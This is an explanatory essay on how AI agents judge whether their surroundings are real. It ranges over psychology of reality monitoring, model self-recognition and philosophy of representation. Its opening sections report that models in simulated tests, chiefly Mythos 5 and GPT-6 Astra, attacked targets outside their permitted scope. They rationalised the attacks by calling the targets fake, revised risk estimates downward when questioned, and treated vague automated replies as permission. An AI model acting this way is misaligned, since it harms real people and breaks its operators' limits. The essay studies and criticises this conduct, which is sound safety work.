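Repeating these attacks on the real internet would be irresponsible, so most of the evidence about how often models behave this way comes from simulations. Anthropic built an exercise that models could solve only by going outside its stated limits. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model had said, correctly this time, that at least some of what it was dealing with was fake.

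That makes the results hard to interpret. A model that had noticed real flaws in the simulation might have held back on the actual internet. In addition, another model controlled the exercise and was trying to provoke bad behaviour, so 82% is not an estimate of how often Mythos 5 would do this in ordinary use.

The replays are closer to the real events, but they began partway through a run, so the model was continuing a course that it or another model had already taken. When a replay went on for several steps, a language model made up the new tool results, so any evidence of a real system was in a sense false. In one AISI experiment, models investigated the maintainer. Mythos 5 always reported that the maintainer was simulated, while the other models often reported that the maintainer was real. Järviniemi and colleagues point out that it is unclear what a reasonable model should have concluded,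 since the investigation was itself simulated.

Newer Claude models behaved better in most of these tests, but they were also more likely to recognise that their alignment was being tested, so Järviniemi and colleagues could not say how much of the improvement would carry over to real use. The comparison between the 79% and the 1% largely avoids these problems because every tool result in it came from the original incident.

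### Acting on a 5% chance

At one point in the replays, Anthropic asked Mythos 5 how likely it was that its target was real, and it answered 5%. Anthropic reminded the model that it had said it would not take this step against a real target, and asked why it was going ahead. Mythos 5 replied that the 5% had been a lazy hedge and that the true figure was 1% to 2% or less. It added that the step was only registering an account, and that it would stop if it met a genuine-looking identity check.

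It had seen no new evidence between the two answers, so its estimate should not have changed. Nor would the lower figure have justified the attack. Let p be the probability that the target is real, B the benefit of finishing the exercise if the target is simulated, and H the harm if it is real. If finishing has no value when the target is real, attacking is worthwhile on average only if

(1 − p) × B > p × H

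If the probability p that the target is real is 5%, an attack makes sense only if the harm to real people would be less than 19 times the benefit of solving the exercise. At 1%, the harm must be less than 99 times the benefit. Suppose the harm is 1,000 times the benefit, and count the benefit as 1. At 5%, the expected harm is 50 and the expected benefit is 0.95. At 1%, the expected harm is still 10. The attack would make sense only if p were below about 0.1%, and to get there from 5% the model would need evidence about 53 times as likely in a simulation as in reality.

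The calculation assumes that the model must either attack or give up, but it can often ask somebody. If asking would settle the matter and its drawbacks amount to a tenth of the exercise's value, then at a 5% chance that the target is real, asking is worth doing whenever the harm would be more than twice the exercise's value.

An agent that is unsure whether its surroundings are real can avoid doing this calculation every time by doing only what would be acceptable if they were. This rule protects people when the agent wrongly suspects a simulation. It also removes an incentive for bad reasoning, because deciding that a target is simulated no longer allows the agent to do anything more. And if the agent behaves the same way whatever it suspects, its developers can learn more from tests.

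The rule would not have stopped Opus 4.7, which knew its target was real, so an agent also has to ask whether it has permission. In 75% of answers, Opus 4.7 said it was authorised, but when Anthropic asked who had given the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model always conceded that its actions were not permitted.

A model can also be too cautious. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, says a model should not refuse reasonable requests by citing "possible but highly unlikely harms", or check in more often than a simple task needs. It equally says that a model should not take actions that could cause severe or irreversible harm, even if somebody has asked for them. The document adds that honesty partly means "refusing to deceive yourself". A model that lowers its estimate of harm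 because somebody has questioned its plan fails that standard.

Anthropic had to weigh these drawbacks when it trained Mythos 5. It trained one version with a few tasks designed to teach appropriate limits, such as impossible tasks that reward a model for accepting failure. Weak evidence suggested that these tasks made the model lazier. Anthropic trained a second version without them, and also penalised it for asking unnecessary questions. Employees found the second version much more usable, and Anthropic released it. The company now thinks that removing the tasks was a mistake and that they did not particularly contribute to the laziness.

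A model that follows the rule can still be useful in a hacking exercise. The testers have authorised attacks on the targets they name, so the model can attack those whether or not they are real, and only has to avoid attacking anything else.

Souly and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra often wrote that it should treat its surroundings as real, in one case "act as if side effects real", but did not consistently refrain from attacking afterwards. In the ten scenarios that had most often led it to misbehave, it asked for permission at least once in 82% of runs. The only reply was an automated message telling it to use its best judgement, and in 44% of runs it treated that as approval. Anthropic's research model was also inconsistent. When asked whether it would go ahead if it were certain that its target was real, it said no in 225 of 300 answers, but in 210 of those it carried on anyway, usually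 arguing that the target was simulated.

Clearer instructions help. When Souly and colleagues added a sentence saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, GPT-6 Astra's most severe attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The old wording turned out to be false, which could give a model that noticed a reason to doubt either its instructions or its surroundings. The new wording would have applied whether the internet was real or simulated.

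## Telling one's own output from what the world supplied

As an agent works, a growing share of what it reads is text it wrote itself. That text can remind it of what it has already worked out, but it isn't a new observation of the world. An agent that loses track of which text it wrote can mistake its own guess for an observation.

People have a similar problem whenever they imagine something. Psychologists use the term reality monitoring for deciding whether you perceived something or produced it yourself.

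### How people tell imagination from perception

Imagination is easy to confuse with perception because the two use much of the same brain machinery. Dijkstra, Fleming and Shea (2026), in *Why do we need imagination–reality monitoring?*, give the example of picturing whether a couch will fit through a door, which requires what you have learned from seeing and moving real objects. A separate system for imagination would need its own copy of that knowledge, so sharing one system is more efficient. But activity in the shared system can then mean either that a couch is in the doorway or that you are picturing one there.

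The same question comes up in memory, where Marcia Johnson and Carol Raye reviewed the early research in 1981. *The neural signature of reality‐monitoring* explains that, in the theory Johnson went on to develop, memories have no label giving their source, and people infer it from clues. Memories of real events usually contain more sensory detail, while memories of imagined ones contain more traces of the mental work of imagining.

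In 1910, the psychologist Mary Cheves West Perky asked people to imagine objects at a spot on a wall and secretly projected pictures of the same objects there. They all mistook the pictures for their own mental images. Later attempts to repeat this had mixed results. One reason, according to Quanta Magazine (2023), is that some studies tested each person many times, and people who guess the purpose of a test tend to change their answers.

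Dijkstra and Fleming (2023), in *Subjective signal strength distinguishes reality from imagination*, avoided this by testing each person only once. Their 272 participants looked at flickering visual noise, imagined a pattern of tilted stripes and rated how vivid it was from 1 to 5. On the tenth and last trial, faint real stripes gradually appeared. They tilted the same way as the imagined stripes for about half the participants and the other way for the rest. The researchers then asked whether there had really been stripes on the screen.

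If the brain discounts whatever it is trying to imagine, as Perky's result suggests, people should miss matching stripes more often. In fact, 41% of participants said that the matching stripes were real, compared with 25% for the others. Those who called the matching stripes real also rated their imagery as more vivid, at 3.12 on average against 2.16. Dijkstra and Fleming concluded that the brain adds the two signals together and calls the result real if

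imagined strength + weight × perceived strength > threshold

Their simulations used a threshold of 2.5. With a weight of 1, imagery of strength 2 and real stripes of strength 1 add up to 3, so the person correctly says that the stripes are real. Imagery of strength 3 with no stripes also adds up to 3, which produces a false alarm. Imagery of strength 1 and real stripes of strength 1 add up to only 2, so the person dismisses the real stripes.

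People made both errors. In a second experiment, about 40 of 339 participants said there were stripes when there never were any, and their imagery was more vivid than other people's. In the first experiment, however, people who dismissed the matching stripes had reported more vivid imagery on earlier trials than people who accepted them. If everyone used the same fixed threshold, we would expect the reverse, so people may adjust their threshold to how vivid their imagery usually is. If Dijkstra, Mazor and Fleming (2024) are right that confidence ratings do not distinguish imagination from reality, asking people how sure they are would not expose the mistakes.

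*A neural basis for distinguishing imagination from reality* (Dijkstra, von Rein and colleagues, 2025) looked for the combined signal in brain scans, using a similar task with stripes present half the time. Activity in the fusiform gyrus, a region near the temples, predicted whether people called a pattern real, even when they had only imagined it. A second region, the anterior insula, seemed to turn this signal into a yes-or-no judgment. These findings are correlations, and Dijkstra told Scientific American that the team still had to test whether stimulating the fusiform gyrus changes what people think is real.

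Strength can't be the only clue. Dijkstra points out that someone who vividly imagines a pink elephant is unlikely to think it is real, because pink elephants don't exist. *Imagery*, a research review, adds that people can often summon and move mental images at will, which they can't do with real objects.

Gershman (2019), in *The Generative Adversarial Brain*, suggests that the brain learns to make this judgement in the way that some AI systems learn to make pictures. In a generative adversarial network, a program called the generator produces fake pictures and another, the discriminator, tries to tell them from real ones. Each improves by competing with the other. In the brain, imagination would be the generator and reality monitoring the discriminator. If real and fake pictures are equally common, the best possible discriminator estimates the probability that a picture is real as

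(probability of the picture among real ones) / (its probability among real ones + its probability among fakes)

A perfect generator makes these two probabilities equal, so the discriminator always answers one half and can only guess. *Beyond the reducing valve* makes the same point about fully trained networks. If imagination became that good, the brain would need a clue besides the image itself, such as a record of having meant to imagine it. Gershman's idea is still speculative, and researchers disagree about where the discriminator would be. Hakwan Lau favours the prefrontal cortex, according to *Sharing the World*, while *A role for cortical interneurons as adversarial discriminators* proposes a type of cell found throughout the cortex.

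The brain seems to keep a record of its own actions when it moves the body. As it sends a command to the muscles, it also sends a copy to the sensory system, which may be why people can't tickle themselves.

### When a model treats its own choice as evidence

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, compare this copy to something AI agents need. They studied sequence models, which learn to predict the next item in a sequence, such as the next word of a document. To act, such a model picks a likely next item, adds it to the sequence, and then treats its own choice as it would treat someone else's.

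Suppose a hidden bit is 0 or 1 with equal chance, and experts who know the bit always write it down correctly. A model trained on their records learns that the written digit matches the bit. Now the model has to write a digit without seeing the bit. It has no reason to prefer either, so it picks at random and writes 1. If it then applies Bayes' rule to what is on the page, it gets

P(bit is 1, given a written 1) = (1 × ½) / (1 × ½ + 0 × ½) = 1

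The model is now certain that the bit is 1. That would be right if an expert had written the digit, but the model was just as likely to write 1 when the bit was 0. Ortega and colleagues call this a delusion. To avoid it, the model has to treat its choice as an intervention, meaning that it set the digit itself without knowing the bit. The probability of writing 1 is then one half whatever the bit is:

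P(bit is 1, given that the model chose to write 1) = (½ × ½) / (½ × ½ + ½ × ½) = ½

The model's own choice has a likelihood ratio of one, so it should not change the model's estimate. In Ortega and colleagues' version of the problem, one box contains a prize and another a frog. A deluded model expects the prize whichever box it opens, but it gets the frog half the time.

Experts who sometimes make mistakes cause a milder delusion, but it can grow. Suppose that they are right 90% of the time, independently on each attempt. After writing its first 1, the model assigns a 90% probability to the bit being 1. If it writes another digit, it has an 82% chance of choosing 1 again, which would raise its estimate to about 99%. It has still observed nothing, so the correct figure is 50%.

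The delusion also weakens the effect of real evidence. Suppose a test that is right 80% of the time reports that the bit is 0. The model's estimate that the bit is 1 should fall from 50% to 20%. If the model has already written one 1 itself, the estimate falls only to 69%, and if it has written two, the estimate is still about 95%.

An agent could mistake its own guess about a database for a checked fact. Engineers mostly write "this is the practice copy" in their notes after checking. An agent trained on such notes might write the same sentence as a guess, then read it as though somebody had checked.

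A model can safely treat its own choices as evidence if it already knows the bit or can learn it from its other inputs. An action is also good evidence about its effects. An agent that has just switched off a server has reason to think the server is off, though it should still check.

The argument applies most directly to models that only imitate. Ortega and colleagues also show that training can teach a model to treat its actions as interventions, if the training corrects the model using what an expert would have done in its place. Chat models get further training on their replies, which may teach them something similar. To use this, a model would have to know which text is its own. The conversation format marks the turns that the model is supposed to have written, but a developer can also insert text, called a prefill, into those turns.

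### Whether models can recognise their own text

A model might recognise its own text by its style. In *Know Thyself?* (2025), most models did worse than a 90% baseline when asked whether they had written a text. When asked which of ten models had written it, they did about as well as chance.

*Self-Generated Text Recognition* (St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 21 models and found that how well they recognised their own text depended heavily on the test. Models did better when picking their own text from a pair than when judging one text at a time. They also tended to claim whichever text they judged better, so they did very well against much weaker models and worse than chance against stronger ones. This tendency doesn't fully explain the results, because St. Amand and colleagues estimated that 21 of 23 model set-ups would beat chance against an equally capable model,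 17 of them clearly.

A model's activations may contain more information about whether it wrote a text than its answers do. *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) found that a model's activations clearly separate its own news summaries from ones people wrote. However, this difference may reflect machine writing in general rather than the model's own writing.

A model might also compare the text with what it had been about to say. Lindsey (2026) tested this at Anthropic in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. Lindsey showed Claude models a sentence and asked for the first word that came to mind, but forced the answer to be a random word, such as "bread". When asked whether they had meant to say it, the models usually said it was an accident.

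Lindsey then repeated the test while adding the pattern of activations for "bread" to the model's processing of the original sentence. Across 50 pairs of sentences and words, Claude Opus 4.1 called the word an accident less often. Neither adding the pattern for an unrelated word nor adding the right pattern after the forced answer had this effect. The model was therefore checking the word at least partly against its earlier activations. It also made up reasons for having thought of "bread".

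In a related experiment, Lindsey added a concept to a model's activations and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. Even with the best settings, Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed and named the concept only about 20% of the time, with almost no false alarms. Lindsey calls such abilities "highly unreliable".

Researchers repeated the injected-thought experiment on open models in 2026. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) found that noticing an injection is separate from knowing what it was about, and that the results depend heavily on the prompt. *Latent Introspection* (2026) found signs inside Qwen-32B that it had detected an injection, although by default its answers denied it. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that adding accurate information about introspection to the prompt raised detection in one replication from 0.3% to 39.9%. A model that denies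 noticing an injection may therefore report it under a different prompt.

In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) found more evidence that models compare text with an earlier plan. They asked Llama 3.1 70B to describe a food of its choice and then say whether somebody else had written the start of its answer. Before the model gave its verdict, they replaced its stored processing of the question with its processing of a question about haggis. If the model had freely chosen another food, it could then wrongly conclude that somebody else had started its answer. They produced this error in all eight topics they tried.

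In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on harmless preferences, such as whether they prefer indie games or blockbusters. They kept only the questions that a model answered consistently, inserted text favouring the opposite choice into its side of the conversation, and asked the model whether it had written everything there. Claude Opus 4.5 flagged between 9% and 35% of these insertions, depending on where they were, and never flagged an unaltered conversation. A flag was therefore strong evidence of tampering. The absence of a flag raises the odds that the text is genuine by a factor of only about 1.5, even at the 35% detection rate.

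Opus 4.5 noticed 95% of insertions into its reasoning with the most helpful prompt that Wang and colleagues tried. But when models only had to continue a conversation, they almost never mentioned that somebody had replaced one of their turns.

Some of the clues models used had little to do with authorship. Opus 4.5 referred to hidden formatting tags that the testing software had added by accident. Gemini and GPT-5.2 were more likely to identify programming work as their own if it had succeeded, much as St. Amand and colleagues' models identified the better text as theirs. Claude Opus 4.6 classified almost everything in the programming test as not its own, including most of the successful work it had produced.

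### Growing confidence in a repeated claim

Models also react to their own text without being asked about it. Asvin G. and Lindsey found that chat models were three to four times less uncertain about the next word when reading their own text than when reading other text. The effect was almost absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and largest in those with about 70 billion. It appears to work separately from the comparison with an earlier plan.

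This is partly because an unsurprising word makes a model less uncertain about the words that follow, and a model's own words are rarely surprising to it. In a chat format, Llama's uncertainty fell even after words that were exactly as surprising as expected.

A model may become more confident in a claim partly because it has repeated it, though none of these studies tested this. The model would treat each repetition as a little more evidence, as in the hidden-bit example, which would make the next repetition more likely. This could have contributed to Mythos 5's growing certainty that the real internet was simulated. But a model can be sure of the next word without being sure that the claim is true, and it may repeat itself for other reasons, such as to justify its plan.

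Researchers could test the idea by replaying a run with the model's own statements about its surroundings removed and every tool result left in place. If repetition contributed to the model's certainty, the model should be less certain in the replay. An agent could do something similar during a task by making its estimate again from the tool results alone.

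## What makes a representation a faithful likeness

An agent may know that a diagram came from someone else and still not know whether it is accurate. In the earlier database example, the company's diagram may be out of date and missing several tables, but it is still a diagram of that database. What makes it a diagram of that database is therefore a separate question from what would make it accurate.

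Nguyen and Frigg, in *Scientific Representation* (2022), describe a shipbuilder who has to choose a new engine for an ocean liner and tests a model of the liner in a tank of water. If the shipbuilder doesn't know the liner's shape and uses an empty barrel, the barrel is a bad model, but it is still a model of the liner. A theory of representation therefore has to allow for bad models.

### Resemblance

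The philosopher Nelson Goodman argued that resemblance isn't enough to make a picture represent something. His first objection was that resemblance works in both directions. If a photograph resembles the cracked wing of an aeroplane, the wing also resembles the photograph, but it doesn't represent the photograph. His second was that everything resembles itself, but most things don't represent themselves. Some theories of similarity allow one thing to resemble another more than the other resembles it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Representation* (2016) points out that these theories answer Goodman's first objection but not his second.

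Hilary Putnam imagined an ant that crawls across sand and happens to leave a line that looks like Winston Churchill. The ant has never seen Churchill and was not trying to draw him, so Putnam denies that it has made a picture of him. Explaining representation by resemblance also makes it hard to account for inaccurate pictures. If a portrait must resemble its sitter in the relevant respects, one that gets those respects wrong is not a portrait of the sitter at all.

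Ronald Giere replied that representing is something people do. A scientist uses a model to stand for a target and proposes that the two are similar in certain respects, for a certain purpose. The proposal runs from model to target, and it can be false, so a model can represent its target badly. But on this account the scientist's use of the model makes it a representation, and similarity matters only to whether it is accurate.

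In the 2003 paper *Scientific representation*, Mauricio Suárez argued that similarity is a common means of representing something but is not what representation consists of. *Representation and similarity* replies that his arguments do not refute the intuition that representation involves similarity. Both sides are partly right about the database diagram. The company made it a diagram of this database by using it as one, but nobody would consult it if it were not similar to the database in some way.

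### Shared structure

Other philosophers say that a model has to share its target's structure. Two structures are isomorphic if we can pair off their parts so that a relation holds between parts of one exactly when the matching relation holds between their counterparts in the other. For example, a perfect database diagram has one box for each table and one line for each link.

Suárez objected that this theory has the same problems as resemblance. Isomorphism works in both directions, so the database would also represent the diagram. And a diagram with a mistake in it is not isomorphic to its database, so it would not represent the database at all. Weaker mappings can leave out some links and need not work both ways. But everything still maps onto itself, so everything would represent itself, and it is unclear how these mappings could allow for a diagram that shows a link the database doesn't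 contain.

The same structure also fits many targets. The equation for a swinging pendulum describes a certain electric circuit as well, so the equation's structure can't determine which of the two it is about.

The mathematician Max Newman pointed out in 1928 that any set of objects can be said to have a given structure, as long as it has the right number of members. Suppose a diagram has three boxes, for customers, orders and products, with a line from customers to orders and another from orders to products. Compare it with a cup, a shoe and a spoon. If a relation is just a list of pairs, we can define one that holds between the cup and the shoe, between the shoe and the spoon, and between no other pair. Under that relation, the three objects are isomorphic to the diagram. Unless we restrict which relations count, saying that something has the diagram's structure therefore tells us little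 more than that it has three parts.

Defenders of shared structure can reply, as Giere did, that the user decides which relation the lines stand for. The company meant links between tables, not an arbitrary list of pairs. But this reply does not help researchers who want to know what a neural network represents, because nobody drew the network's activations as a diagram of anything.

Some of those researchers use causal abstraction to test whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. They look for the part of the activations that corresponds to one step of the algorithm, such as deciding whether a sentence has a plural subject. They run the network on one sentence, replace that part with its value from another sentence, and check whether the output changes as it would if the network were using the algorithm. They usually have to transform the activations first to find the right part.

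Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that under fairly weak assumptions, any network matches any algorithm if the transformation between them can be as complicated as we like. In one experiment, language models with random parameters, which had learned nothing, matched an algorithm perfectly.

The proof does not cover linear transformations, which can only stretch, rotate and combine directions in the activations, and which most researchers were already using. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) showed that these can produce false matches too. They imagined a normal language model with one extra neuron, which records whether a sentence is about a man or a woman but has no effect on anything. The model also has a direction that controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. A linear transformation can combine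 the two into one diagonal direction. Replacing the value along this diagonal from a sentence about a man with the value from a sentence about a woman also pushes the model towards a plural verb, so the model seems to follow the absurd rule that women take "are". They found similar false matches in real models, in tests of grammar and two-digit addition.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) compares the 2025 result with older arguments by Putnam and John Searle, who worried that almost any physical system could count as running any program. It accepts that such a network implements the algorithm in a minimal sense, but asks whether the algorithm helps predict what the network will do with new inputs. If a network really has a step for checking that a price lies between two numbers, that step should still work when the price is in Turkish lira instead of Canadian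 dollars.

It also gives three conditions for an internal state to represent something. The state must carry information about the thing, the system must use that information, and it must be possible for the state to be wrong. The extra neuron meets the first condition but not the second, because the model never uses the information the neuron carries.

### Use and interpretation

Bas van Fraassen holds that nothing is a representation unless people have "used, made, or taken" it to represent something in a certain way. In the case of Alexey Grigorev's lost database, the accuracy of the old state file likewise depended on what the agent took it to describe. The file was wrong as a list of duplicates but may have been accurate as a list of the teaching platform's infrastructure.

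Using something as a representation does not by itself explain how anyone learns from it. Craig Callender and Jonathan Cohen say that a salt shaker can represent Madagascar if somebody says it does. Critics reply that nobody could learn anything about Madagascar by looking at the salt shaker. Callender and Cohen accept that some representations are more useful than others, but they treat usefulness as separate from whether something is a representation.

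Nguyen and Frigg try to explain the useful ones with what they call the DEKI account, after its four parts: denotation, exemplification, keying-up and imputation. It can be applied to the shipbuilder's tank test, using invented figures and a model 1/25 as long as the liner:

1. The model denotes the liner, because the shipbuilder uses it to stand for the liner.
2. The model exemplifies some of its properties, which means that it has them and serves as a sample of them. (A paint chip is a sample of its colour but not of its rectangular shape.) Here the properties are the model's speed, 2 metres per second, and the resistance from the waves it makes, 40 newtons.
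3. A key converts these into properties of a full-sized ship. According to a rule that the engineer William Froude worked out in the nineteenth century, speed increases with the square root of the length and wave resistance with its cube. So 2 metres per second becomes 2 × 5 = 10, and 40 newtons becomes 40 × 25³ = 625,000.
4. The shipbuilder imputes the result to the liner, by claiming that it will meet 625,000 newtons of wave resistance at 10 metres per second.

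The claim is accurate if the liner does meet 625,000 newtons of resistance. Multiplying the 40 newtons by 25 instead would give 1,000 newtons, which is 625 times too low, even though the model and measurements are the same.

A key can also make an unrealistic model useful. Nguyen and Frigg imagine a stunt planner who needs to know how fast a car must go to jump across a half-open drawbridge. The planner's model is a perfect sphere that flies between two ramps in a vacuum. If the bridge is l metres long and each half is raised to an angle α, the gap is l × (1 − cos α). A sphere launched at that angle with speed v travels v² × sin 2α / g before it comes down to the same height, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. The lowest safe speed is therefore

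v = √(g × l × (1 − cos α) / sin 2α)

For a 60-metre bridge at 30 degrees, the model gives a speed of about 9.5 metres per second. A driver who took the figure literally would end up in the river, because air slows a real car down. If the key is that a real car must go faster than the sphere, the same model gives the planner a true and useful lower limit. But a sensible key cannot fix every mistake. If the planner thought the angle was 15 degrees when it was 30, the model would give 6.3 metres per second, and the planner would have no reason to correct it to 9.5.

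Jared Millson and Mark Risjord object that the DEKI account can't distinguish justified conclusions from unjustified ones, since even the shipbuilder who multiplies by 25 has a key. A defender could answer that the account only explains what the shipbuilder is claiming about the liner, and that experience with earlier ships shows which key to trust. That seems reasonable, but it means an agent can follow all four steps correctly and still have no reason to believe the result.

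Chakravartty (2009), in *Informational versus functional theories of scientific representation*, calls the conflict between theories based on similarity or structure and theories based on use "apparent". The two kinds of theory fit together well if a representation's use determines its subject and the claim it expresses, and some kind of match with the target determines whether that claim is true.

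### Distortion depends on the standard

No flat map of the Earth can show every distance correctly, even if we allow for scale. This follows from a theorem that Carl Friedrich Gauss proved in 1827, but a simple case shows why. The equator is about 40,000 kilometres long, and every point on it is about 10,000 kilometres from the North Pole. On a flat map that kept those distances from the pole, the equator would be a circle with a radius of 10,000 kilometres and a circumference of about 62,800 kilometres. The map has to get either the distance to the pole or the length of the equator wrong.

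A flat map of the globe can't keep both angles and areas correct, so mapmakers choose what to keep. Gerardus Mercator's map of 1569 keeps angles, so a sailor can draw a straight line between two ports and follow a constant compass bearing. Circles of latitude get shorter towards the poles, in proportion to the cosine of the latitude, but Mercator drew them all the same length. At latitude 60, where the cosine is one half, this stretches everything to twice its width. To keep angles correct, the map must also stretch everything to twice its height, which multiplies areas by four. Another kind of map keeps areas correct by halving the height at that latitude instead, so a square field appears four times as wide as it is high.

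An agent that used Mercator's map to compare the areas of two forests could be wrong by a factor of four. If it knew how the map worked, it could read the same map with a better key, dividing each area by the right factor, and get a good answer.

A caricature can be wrong in every measurement and still be easy to recognise. One way to make a caricature by computer is to exaggerate how a face differs from the average:

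caricature = average + k × (face − average)

Suppose the average nose is 50 millimetres long and the average gap between the eyes is 32 millimetres, and a politician has a 55-millimetre nose and a 30-millimetre gap. A caricature with k = 2 doubles each difference from the average, giving a nose of 60 millimetres and a gap of 28. Both measurements are wrong, but the drawing correctly shows that the politician has a long nose and close-set eyes. Anyone who knew the averages and k could calculate the exact measurements from the drawing.

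Information theory has a formal way to state which differences matter. A distortion measure, an idea that Claude Shannon developed in papers of 1948 and 1959, assigns a cost d(x, y) to representing x as y. The overall distortion is the average cost:

D = the sum over all x and y of P(x, y) × d(x, y)

where P(x, y) is the probability that the original is x and the representation is y. Shannon showed how much information a representation needs if its average distortion must stay below a given level. For a long series of fair coin flips, a perfect record takes one bit per flip. If 11% of the recorded flips may be wrong, half a bit per flip is enough.

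The theory does not determine which penalties for errors to use, and different penalties can reverse the ranking of two representations. For example, suppose a robot has two maps of a room. Map A puts all four walls 10 centimetres from their true positions. Map B has three walls exactly right and the fourth 30 centimetres out.

| Standard | Map A | Map B | Better map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error | 10 cm | 7.5 cm | B |
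| Average squared error | 100 cm² | 225 cm² | A |
| Walls in the wrong place | 4 | 1 | B |
| Walls more than 20 cm out | 0 | 1 | A |

Which map is more distorted depends on the standard used to judge them. A robot that keeps 20 centimetres away from walls should prefer map A, because with map B it could hit the fourth wall.

### Measuring closeness to the truth

Closeness to the truth may be a standard that does not depend on anybody's choice. The solar system has eight planets, so "there are nine planets" is false, but it seems much closer to the truth than "there are nine billion planets". Karl Popper wanted to define this closeness, which he called verisimilitude, because he thought that science makes progress even though most scientific theories are false.

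The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truthlikeness* (2001) explains that Popper's 1963 definition compares theories by their consequences. Theory A is closer to the truth than theory B if A has all of B's true consequences, has no false consequences that B lacks, and either has an additional true consequence or avoids one of B's false ones. Pavel Tichý and David Miller independently showed in 1974 that, under this definition, no false theory is closer to the truth than another.

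Oddie and Cevolani (2022), in *Why Popper’s definition of truthlikeness fails*, give a short proof. Suppose that A and B are both false. There are two ways in which A could do better:

- A has a true consequence that B lacks. Join it to any false consequence of A with "and". The result is false, and it follows from A but not from B, so A also has an extra false consequence.
- B has a false consequence that A lacks. Call it g, and let f be any false consequence of A. "If f, then g" is true, because logicians count an "if" statement as true whenever its first part is false. It follows from B, but not from A, since A would then imply g. So B also has an extra true consequence.

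On a hot, rainy and windy day, the forecast "cold, rainy and windy" looks better than "cold, dry and still" because it gets the rain and wind right. But it implies the falsehood "it is cold and rainy", which the second forecast does not. The second forecast also implies "if it is cold, it is dry", which counts as true because it isn't cold.

Popper considered comparing theories only by their true consequences, but this would let any false theory get closer to the truth by adding claims, however wrong. "There are nine planets, and they are all made of green cheese" would count as closer to the truth than "there are nine planets". *Some Remarks on Popper's Qualitative Criterion of Verisimilitude* (Fine, 2019) defends Popper's original account as a structural criterion, similar to what economists call a Pareto criterion, under which one option beats another if it is better in some respect and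 worse in none. Such a criterion can be reasonable even if it leaves most pairs of theories unranked.

### Miller's weather example

Tichý proposed measuring how close a description is to the truth by counting its mistakes. If the day is hot, rainy and windy, "cold, rainy and windy" contains one mistake and "cold, dry and still" contains three.

Miller replied by describing the same weather in different words. Call the weather "Minnesotan" if it is hot exactly when it is rainy, that is, if it is either hot and rainy or cold and dry. Call it "Arizonan" if it is either hot and windy or cold and still. The true weather is then hot, Minnesotan and Arizonan. Eyre (2024), in *Corroboration and uncertainty*, lists all eight possible forecasts in both vocabularies:

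| Forecast | Mistakes | The same forecast in Miller's words | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| hot, rainy, windy | 0 | hot, Minnesotan, Arizonan | 0 |
| hot, rainy, still | 1 | hot, Minnesotan, not Arizonan | 1 |
| hot, dry, windy | 1 | hot, not Minnesotan, Arizonan | 1 |
| hot, dry, still | 2 | hot, not Minnesotan, not Arizonan | 2 |
| cold, rainy, windy | 1 | cold, not Minnesotan, not Arizonan | 3 |
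| cold, rainy, still | 2 | cold, not Minnesotan, Arizonan | 2 |
| cold, dry, windy | 2 | cold, Minnesotan, not Arizonan | 2 |
| cold, dry, still | 3 | cold, Minnesotan, Arizonan | 1 |

"Cold, rainy, windy" now makes three mistakes and "cold, dry, still" makes one, although neither the forecasts nor the weather has changed.

Logic alone does not favour our words over Miller's. His may seem artificial because he defined them in terms of ours, but somebody who grew up with his words could define ours in the same way. They could define rainy weather as weather that is hot exactly when it is Minnesotan.

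Some philosophers reply that the world settles which properties are genuine. On their view, rain is a genuine property and being Minnesotan is not, and science gradually discovers which properties are genuine. Britton, in *The problem of verisimilitude and counting partially identical properties*, agrees that the solution needs a claim about the nature of properties, and rejects Eric Barnes's attempt to solve the problem by looking at what we can know. But until we know which properties are genuine, we can't tell which forecast is closer to the truth. Suppose an agent learns only that it is raining. In our words, "cold, rainy, windy" must be closer to the truth than "cold, dry, windy", because the two differ only about rain. In Miller's words, it can be further away, because it can make three mistakes while the other makes two.

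Tichý instead denied that the two vocabularies describe the same possibilities. "Cold, rainy, windy" is one step from the truth in one vocabulary and three steps in the other. If a possibility's identity depends partly on its distance from other possibilities, then the translation between the vocabularies must be wrong somewhere. But then two groups of forecasters could watch the same sky, reach matching conclusions and differ greatly in how close they were to the truth.

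Eyre, whose approach comes from measurement, argues that we should count mistakes only after asking how they arise. He turns the weather into numbers, with 1 for hot, rainy or windy and −1 for their opposites. The Minnesotan number is heat times rain, and the Arizonan number is heat times wind. He assumes that errors in temperature, rain and wind are independent and equally large, and works out what this implies for errors in Miller's quantities. If H, M and A are the differences between forecast and truth in heat and in Miller's two quantities, the penalty for a forecast works out, apart from a constant factor, as

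H² + (M − H)² + (A − H)²

For "cold, rainy, windy", all three differences are −2, so the penalty is 4 + 0 + 0 = 4. For "cold, dry, still", H is −2 and the other two are 0, so the penalty is 4 + 4 + 4 = 12. Our words give the same penalties. In the first description, getting the temperature wrong also makes both of Miller's quantities wrong, so counting three mistakes would triple-count a single error.

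Eyre admits that other assumptions would reverse the result. If errors in heat, Minnesotan weather and Arizonan weather were independent, Miller's ranking would be the right one. For ordinary forecasts, Eyre's assumption is much more plausible, because thermometers, rain gauges and wind gauges usually go wrong separately. An agent can check which errors are independent, but this does not provide the timeless measure of closeness Popper wanted, because closeness now depends on our estimates of error, which change as instruments improve. Eyre thinks such a measure would be of little use to science anyway.

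Another option is to accept that accuracy depends on purpose. For somebody who wants to fly a kite, "cold, rainy, windy" is a perfect forecast and "hot, rainy, still" is useless. Miller's reversal is then harmless, because the purpose determines which mistakes matter. This view fits science less well because, as Miller has pointed out, scientists often collect evidence they don't expect to affect any decision.

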